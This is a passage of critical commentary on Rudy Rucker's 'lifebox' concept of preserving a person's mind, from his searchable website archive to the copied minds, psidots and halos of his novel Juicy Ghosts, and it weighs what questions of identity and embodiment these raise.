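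Twinking fills the gap in the database. A granddaughter who knew Ned's stories well could make a good guess at his opinion of something he never lived to see, as many people do with a dead parent. But she would be doing the thinking, using her own judgement, and her brother might imagine a rather different Ned. When she stopped, she would go back to being herself and nobody would have died. She preserves only Ned's influence on her. Rucker is cautious too, saying only that he begins "to at least imagine" that he can think like his heroes.

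### Search Rudy's Lifebox

In December 2010, Rucker met the makers of Suzette, a chatbot that had just won the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that try to pass as human. Within days he put his own lifebox online. It is a Google search of his website, where he had been posting large amounts of his writing for years. "AI is not in the picture here at all," Rucker wrote, because large amounts of data and fast hardware would beat the problem "to death" more easily than software that tried to imitate human thought.

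Rucker finds it useful as an aid to his fading memory. He once half remembered a remark about wasting time from *Be Not Content*, a novel he loves, and found his old blog post about it by typing in a few words. While writing *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality*, he searched for "lifebox" and found his 2019 talk.

Commenters on the 2010 post were friendly, but not all were convinced. Francesco Lentini objected that simulated intelligence is not intelligence, and asked whether Rucker really thought a Google search box was anything like immortality. The critic Mark Dery observed that if a lifebox didn't need some ability to interact and learn, a writer's collected works would already be one. He wanted a virtual Rudy he could argue with. Rucker conceded that he had only "a kind of Rudy-data engine", and that such programs would not yet be creative except by throwing unexpected things together.

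Frank McEwen raised the harder objection in a comment under *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality*, where he said he was not sure that a program indistinguishable from him would be "sentient or me". On sentience, Rucker can cite his 1977 argument about a machine that mimics all of a person's behaviour. That argument doesn't cover the lifebox, which mimics only some of what a person says. It also doesn't show that a perfect mimic of McEwen would be McEwen.

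Rucker has suggested letting his lifebox give the interviews he has no time for, and wonders what would happen if people came to prefer it to his "creaky and aging self". He could hardly worry about that if he and the lifebox were the same person. His best reply to McEwen is that he offered the lifebox as a weaker kind of copy from the start. This defence is sound, but it means that "Lifebox Immortality" promises little more than the immortality authors already have through their books.

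### Language models

Bruce Wilcox, one of Suzette's makers, told Rucker in 2010 that a good lifebox would have to index its owner's words by meaning. Rucker replied that working out meanings might be intractable, and that "fairly cheap tricks" would probably do. He was right about the data and the hardware, but wrong to leave AI out. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and can discuss subjects that no keyword search would connect.

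By 2023 Rucker had changed his design for the lifebox. In a note added to his old description of it, he says that nobody needs to interview the owner any more. Instead, he says, one can train a neural network on everything the owner has said and written, adjusting its numerical settings until it matches the way they arrange words.

Ned's lifebox retrieves the stories he told it, whereas a model trained on Ned could invent new sentences in his style about things he never mentioned. That is closer to what Dery asked for and goes some way towards capturing a sensibility. But the model would be a less trustworthy keepsake, because his grandchildren would no longer know which stories were really his.

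Rucker thinks that language models have improved the chances of turning lifeboxes into something like interactive AI. He says, "We're not there yet, but it's a big step." On his web page *Free Books by Rudy Rucker*, updated in November 2024, he says he wants AIs to read his books and train on them because he writes to influence minds of all kinds. A general model trained on his books will mix them with the work of countless other writers, so he may well influence it, but it won't be a separate version of him.

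### Toy ghosts

Somebody has to keep the record running, however good it is. Rucker took up this problem in 2019 while planning the fiction that became *Juicy Ghosts*. In *Toy Ghosts, the Lifebox, and Juicy Ghosts*, he uses "toy ghost" for the thin online imitation of a person that was then almost possible, with a cardboard personality like that of Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's remarks back into questions.

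Rucker had pictured big companies keeping these ghosts on huge supercomputers. His son Rudy Jr., who runs an internet provider, told him that networks now spread most of their storage and processing across many machines, and that those machines would never have room for everyone. The system would therefore keep the ghosts that people visited and delete the others. Rucker compares this to books going out of print.

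It also gives a ghost's enemies a way to kill it. They might not be able to find and erase every scrap of a dead rebel's ghost, but they could hide it from the search engines, and the system would erase it once the visits stopped. They could also attach a troll or a spam advertisement to every visit to drive people away. A ghost might defend itself by self-promotion, like a cat picture that everybody reposts. One reader suggested that it could take paid work and buy its own server.

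A toy ghost, like a reputation, lasts only while other people take an interest in it. A living person doesn't cease to exist when nobody visits, and even the boppers kept their unused recordings on a shelf. Rucker's solution was to move the ghost off the network and into a living body.

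## Juicy Ghosts: a copied mind that needs a living body

Rucker had lost faith in purely digital worlds well before he wrote about juicy ghosts. In *Postsingular*, tiny self-copying machines called nants eat the Earth and use its matter to run a simulated copy of it, people included. The engineer Ond Lutter gets the nants to run in reverse, and they put everything back. Rucker thinks natural matter already computes, far more richly than any machine we could build from it. The water in a brook constantly responds to every pebble, and a simulation would have to leave out most of that detail to save computation.

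In *Notes for Juicy Ghosts* (2021), his working notes, Rucker recalls telling a fellow novelist that chips wouldn't be powerful enough to keep a personality running, so his characters would need computers made of tamed matter. Elsewhere he points out that a rock has an octillion atoms. This count shows how much is going on in a rock, but it doesn't show that a mind needs that much detail or that a rock does anything like thinking.

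In *Hylozoic*, rocks and streams have minds, and people can talk to them. Rucker considered reusing the idea in *Juicy Ghosts*, with a stored mind running on a waterfall or a river stone. He decided against it because he had already written about living rocks, and because it would have undermined the plot, which depends on a stored mind lacking something that a living body has.

### How a juicy ghost works

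In *Juicy Ghosts* (Rucker, 2021), a lifebox is a stored mind running on a server, rather than just an archive that relatives can question. It connects to the world through a psidot, a living slug about an eighth of an inch long that sits on somebody's skin. While the owner is alive, the psidot copies their sensations, thoughts and moods to the lifebox. After the owner dies, the psidot can move to another body. It sends that body's sensations to the lifebox, the lifebox decides what to do, and the psidot works the muscles. Cobb's ice-cream truck controlled a robot in much the same way. Psidots also release "gossip molecules" into the brain to report its moods to the lifebox.

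Mary, an elderly singer who is dying of cancer, asks her neighbour Carson Pflug why nobody copies the lifebox into the new brain. Carson, who works for Skyhive, a company that stores lifeboxes, says that engineers design servers for this kind of data, whereas a brain is a messy product of evolution and can only be filled by living in the world for years. So the mind stays on the server. Once Mary has a new body, she senses a tiny lag, which she compares to wearing glasses "whose legs are ten miles long".

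The psidot's inventor, an excitable hacker named Gee Willikers, claims to have given the lifebox consciousness and juice. To make it conscious, he runs its simulated thoughts through three nested delay loops so that it watches itself watching itself, an idea Rucker credits to Damasio in his notes. The lifebox has juice only while it is linked to a living body, because it then picks up what Gee calls the body's "quantum gestalt", a term nobody explains. In a note from February 2020, Rucker describes an unlinked lifebox as "more like a really good chatbot", with no soul "in the bluesy sense of the word".

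### "Absolute law"

A week or so later, on 13 February 2020, Rucker noticed a problem with his plan to make the servers biological, like nearly everything else in his future. Skyhive's would be a huge mass of yeast, and Gee's would be a redwood tree. But if the server is alive, a lifebox could get its soul from the server. Every lifebox would then be juicy, and "there's no story left at all".

Rucker's "Absolute law" is that a lifebox gets juicy only through a psidot link to a living animal body. His reason is the natural computations of a whole body, with its mitochondria, ribosomes and quantum entanglement. But yeast and redwoods also have mitochondria and ribosomes, so these don't explain why the body must be an animal's. Mary senses them around her when her lifebox moves into Gee's tree, in a scene that Rucker reprints in *Jump Cuts* (2021). Carson half admits the problem in the novel,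 saying that lifeboxes might get "a smidgen of juice" from Skyhive's server.

The psidots posed the same problem, since they are alive too. Rucker asked himself whether a lifebox could get its soul from a psidot sitting on a shelf. He guessed he would have to say yes, so he made psidots pass out within about an hour of losing their host.

Rucker also thought of a more modest reason for a mind to have a body, which is that without one it would have no senses or limbs and would feel lonely and second-rate. He refused to settle for this "weaker justification", but it is more convincing than his other one because it doesn't need a mysterious ingredient. Its drawback for the plot is that a good robot body would meet the need just as well.

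Rucker returned to the question on 29 September 2020. He wrote that people like to feel that they are better than programs, and to suppose "(correctly or not)" that a program without an inner self can't write or make art as well as they can. Sitting at a café table in Santa Cruz, he tried to work out what such a program lacks, and noted the breeze on his bare legs, the specks of chocolate in his teeth and a slight wheeze in his chest. He identified himself with this "realtime stream" of sensation, thought and feeling, and decided that a lifebox on its own doesn't have one.

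The rule that a wasp can house a copied mind but a redwood can't is a story device, and Rucker's notes show him adjusting it whenever the plot was in danger. He does seem to hold the underlying view that a store of memories isn't a full mind unless things keep happening to it. That is plausible, but it doesn't require flesh, since a robot with good sensors would also have a stream of sensations. On the novel's web page, Rucker (2026) describes himself as "supposing" that a digital soul needs a link to a "physical body", which is a much weaker claim than an absolute law.

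### Maurice and the jump cut

Maurice Winch, a young man from Oakland, agrees to assassinate Ross Treadle, a president who has stolen a third term. He carries wasp eggs under his skin and expects to die when they hatch at the inauguration. His friends tell him that his lifebox will make him immortal. He thinks this is a con and that at best he will leave behind a chatbot for admirers to talk to. He compares dying to a jump cut in a film, except that no second shot follows.

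Eight wasps tear their way out of him. Gee shouts in his head to put his psidot, Jilljill, on the last one, and he does so just before the Secret Service shoots him. He wakes up in what seems to be a crumbling Victorian mansion, where Gee tells him he is now a parasite on a wasp. He takes over the wasp's body, stings Treadle to death, and watches the crowd carry his own corpse up the Capitol steps.

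Maurice narrates this part of the novel himself, as "I" both before and after the gap. This makes it easy to accept that he has survived, though a new mind with all his memories would tell the story in exactly the same way.

Gee complicates matters by announcing, before the shooting, that Maurice's lifebox has just become conscious. On one reading, there were two conscious Maurices, one in Washington and one in a redwood in California, and only the second survived. On the other, the psidot had already joined the brain and the lifebox into a single mind, which continued after losing the brain. The second reading makes it more likely that the surviving Maurice is the original. It resembles the gradual replacement that Chalmers distinguishes from scanning, although here most of the replacement happens in one violent step. Maurice never mentions noticing a second self.

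With agents of Treadle's party and its wealthy donors after him, Maurice hops through six dogs. He enjoys it and wonders what it would be like to live in a succession of grubby dogs for years. The dogs also have skills he lacks. As a dachshund, he can't get up the porch steps until he relaxes and lets the dog do it, because "she knows how". If skills are part of what makes a person, some of Maurice's now belong to whichever animal he is using.

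Ernest Hogan, a science fiction writer whom Rucker quotes on the novel's page, calls this side of the book an answer to the complaint that science fiction avoids "the hot, throbbing, sticky stuff that makes life so wonderful". The dog scenes support his view, and they show the value of having a body more convincingly than Gee's talk of quantum gestalts does.

### "But—are you Mary?"

Unlike Cobb, Mary meets her copy while she is still alive. About a week into the recording, she visits her lifebox in a simulated flat, where it looks like her younger self. "I'll take over when you're dead," it tells her, which sounds more like an heir than like Mary herself. When she makes an odd joke, it says it was about to make the same one. But they already disagree about something important. The lifebox says it might sleep with Carson to get an advantage over him. Mary is shocked, partly because Carson's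 wife, Kayla, is her best friend, though she also says she has always wanted to behave like that.

After Mary dies, her lifebox spends perhaps a day or more without a body. The narrator compares this to being on tranquillisers in an airport lounge, which partly fits the living-body rule. But the lifebox feels "a pang of fear" when it learns that no new body is registered to its account, and a chatbot with no soul presumably wouldn't feel fear.

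Carson then puts her psidot on a clone he has grown from a flake of her dandruff. She comes to and finds him undressing. The lifebox still thinks sex would be a useful tactic, but "the full Mary disagrees", and she knocks him down. The narrator credits the clone's perceptions and instinctive emotions for the change, so the body influences Mary's decisions as well as carrying them out.

Kayla isn't convinced that this is her friend Mary, and calls her a Frankenstein monster. Mary replies that she is conscious and keeps telling herself that she is Mary. Kayla says, "So, fine, let's at least say you're conscious. But—are you Mary?" The question matters because a living body could supply everything Rucker wants from it without settling whether the copy is Mary. "I want to be," says Mary, who worries that she isn't as nice as she used to be. Kayla tells her that the old Mary was often nasty, and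 that the psidot may have filtered out some of those memories, which would make the copy incomplete. The two women laugh and are friends again.

Later, Gee transfers Mary's lifebox to a new kind of carrier, and she turns cold. In the scene as reprinted in *Jump Cuts*, he tells her that she is "behaving like a soulless AI". Her clone has normal feelings, and its gossip molecules report them, but Gee has forgotten to install the code that turns the reports into simulated emotions. He adds it, and she blinks out for a second and comes back "more truly juicy".

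A living body and a working link are not enough, because the lifebox also needs the right software. The living body may not be necessary either. The clone sends the lifebox a set of reports about moods, and Rucker says in his notes that lifeboxes only emulate what the chemicals do. If the lifebox needs only these reports, a simulated body could presumably send the same ones. Rucker could answer that the simulation would lack the quantum gestalt, but Mary seemed soulless because code was missing.

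Rucker also nearly included a true duplicate in the novel. In a draft from March 2020, Gee keeps his old body and puts a copy of himself into a clone, "so there will be two of him". Six months later, Rucker removed the second Gee, which also removed the question of which one was the original. He made the cut because he didn't like the possibility of three-way sex scenes with Mary and thought readers wouldn't either.

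A juicy ghost also needs a body that may already belong to somebody. None of the dogs agrees to host Maurice. By the time Mary takes over her clone, it has a few newborn memories of its own, including the feel of rain on its face. When the old Mary dies, her psidot crawls onto Kayla's baby, and Kayla has to pinch it off and shut it in a jar. The psidot later says it had no choice. The Happy Cloak that drove Wendy's clone raised the same worry, but that clone's mind was blank.

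### Rent after death

Carson tells Mary that her first year at Skyhive will be free. Her psidot shows her the contract, which is thousands of pages long, and she skips to the signature box. After her death she explores Skyhive's simulated city and meets the lifebox of Leeta Patel, who helped Maurice kill Treadle. Leeta explains that eventually everyone pays rent, and those who can't afford it have to work. She says lawyer bots wrote the contract and nobody has ever read it. Nearby, dead people are climbing into a pickup truck to take jobs such as ant herder, dragonfly drone and spam amp.

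Mary has already seen one of these workers at her retirement party, without realising what it meant. Carson played the banjo brilliantly, though he had never learned, because a dead man named Zeke was moving his fingers. Zeke earns enough to cover his rent. The owner of the village shop accuses Carson of "renting out inmates from behind the Skyhive pearly gates".

Lifeboxes crave the juice of a living host, but a body of one's own is expensive. Carson charges Mary her house for a new one. Dead people who can't afford a body will take almost any work that lets them borrow one, and Rucker compares them to children in an orphanage hoping for adoption. He had the internet in mind, and says that big companies have lured people into keeping their data and projects in the companies' clouds.

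Whoever owns the server can also change or delete the mind on it. Carson threatens to have Mary erased, though he soon takes it back. Treadle's wealthy backers have stored his lifebox in a bunker in San Francisco, and after the assassination they attach it to a blank clone. They plan to edit him later, because he has never been quite pro-business enough for them. In *Software*, Mr. Frostee assures Cobb that nobody could edit a human mind like that.

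Maurice, still a dachshund, licks the clone's neck. Jilljill defeats Treadle's psidot, and Maurice follows the psidot's connection to the bunker, where he destroys the lifebox with what looks to him like an axe. He then takes over the clone, makes its body fill itself with nitroglycerin and throws himself down a flight of stairs. People later gloat over Treadle's "triple assassination". Everyone involved assumes that killing the original body hadn't killed Treadle, so the whole country seems to hold the pattern view on this point.

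Di Filippo (2021), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Juicy Ghosts by Rudy Rucker*, tells readers of the magazine *Locus* that they will leave the book wishing they could stay. He has written stories with Rucker, so he is a friendly reviewer. He also praises the book's "tough-minded political hardball" in another *Locus* passage, which Rucker quotes on his page. David Agranoff, also quoted there, finds a quieter subject at the edges of the book, in its treatment of aging and of the records that technology keeps of us. The notes support Agranoff's reading. Rucker was in his seventies, like Mary, and several people he knew had recently died. In March 2020 he sat in church behind a woman who had just lost her husband of 59 years, and thought about the day when he or his wife would be left alone.

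### Halos

By October 2020, Rucker was fixated on finding a way to store a lifebox without a server. He writes that he wanted this "for emotional reasons" that probably had to do with being forced to publish many of his books himself. He first wrote *Juicy Ghosts* as a short story, in reaction to Donald Trump's remarks about a third term. According to Rucker, none of the big magazines would take the story, and the publishers who saw the novel turned it down, one saying the assassination was too much. He published the novel through his own press too.

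Rucker tried several carriers for the free lifebox before settling on one. The first was ectoplasm, which got mixed up with religion. Next came the astral bodies of alien snakes, which he dropped within days as absurd. He settled on the halo, a glowing ring or disk that floats above a person's head and holds their lifebox. Rucker knew the physics was make-believe. In one draft he made the halo out of "quintessence" and had Gee explain that he doesn't use the word as scientists do.

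A copied mind with a halo no longer needs a server, but it still needs a body. Near the end of the novel, in the scenes reprinted in *Jump Cuts*, a mob burns Gee's redwood. Maurice begs for help because he thinks the fire will kill him, while Molly, a scientist who already has a halo, calmly enjoys his performance. By the last scene, Gee, Mary and all their friends except the baby have halos linked to living bodies, and Molly rejoices that there are "no more enslaved souls".

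The ending is happy, but that depends on who gets the halos. While planning Mary's story, Rucker had asked himself why rich dead people should deserve new bodies when they had "ruled for their whole lives". A halo would protect them just as well as it protects Mary. Maurice could get rid of Treadle for good only because he could reach the server that held Treadle's mind.
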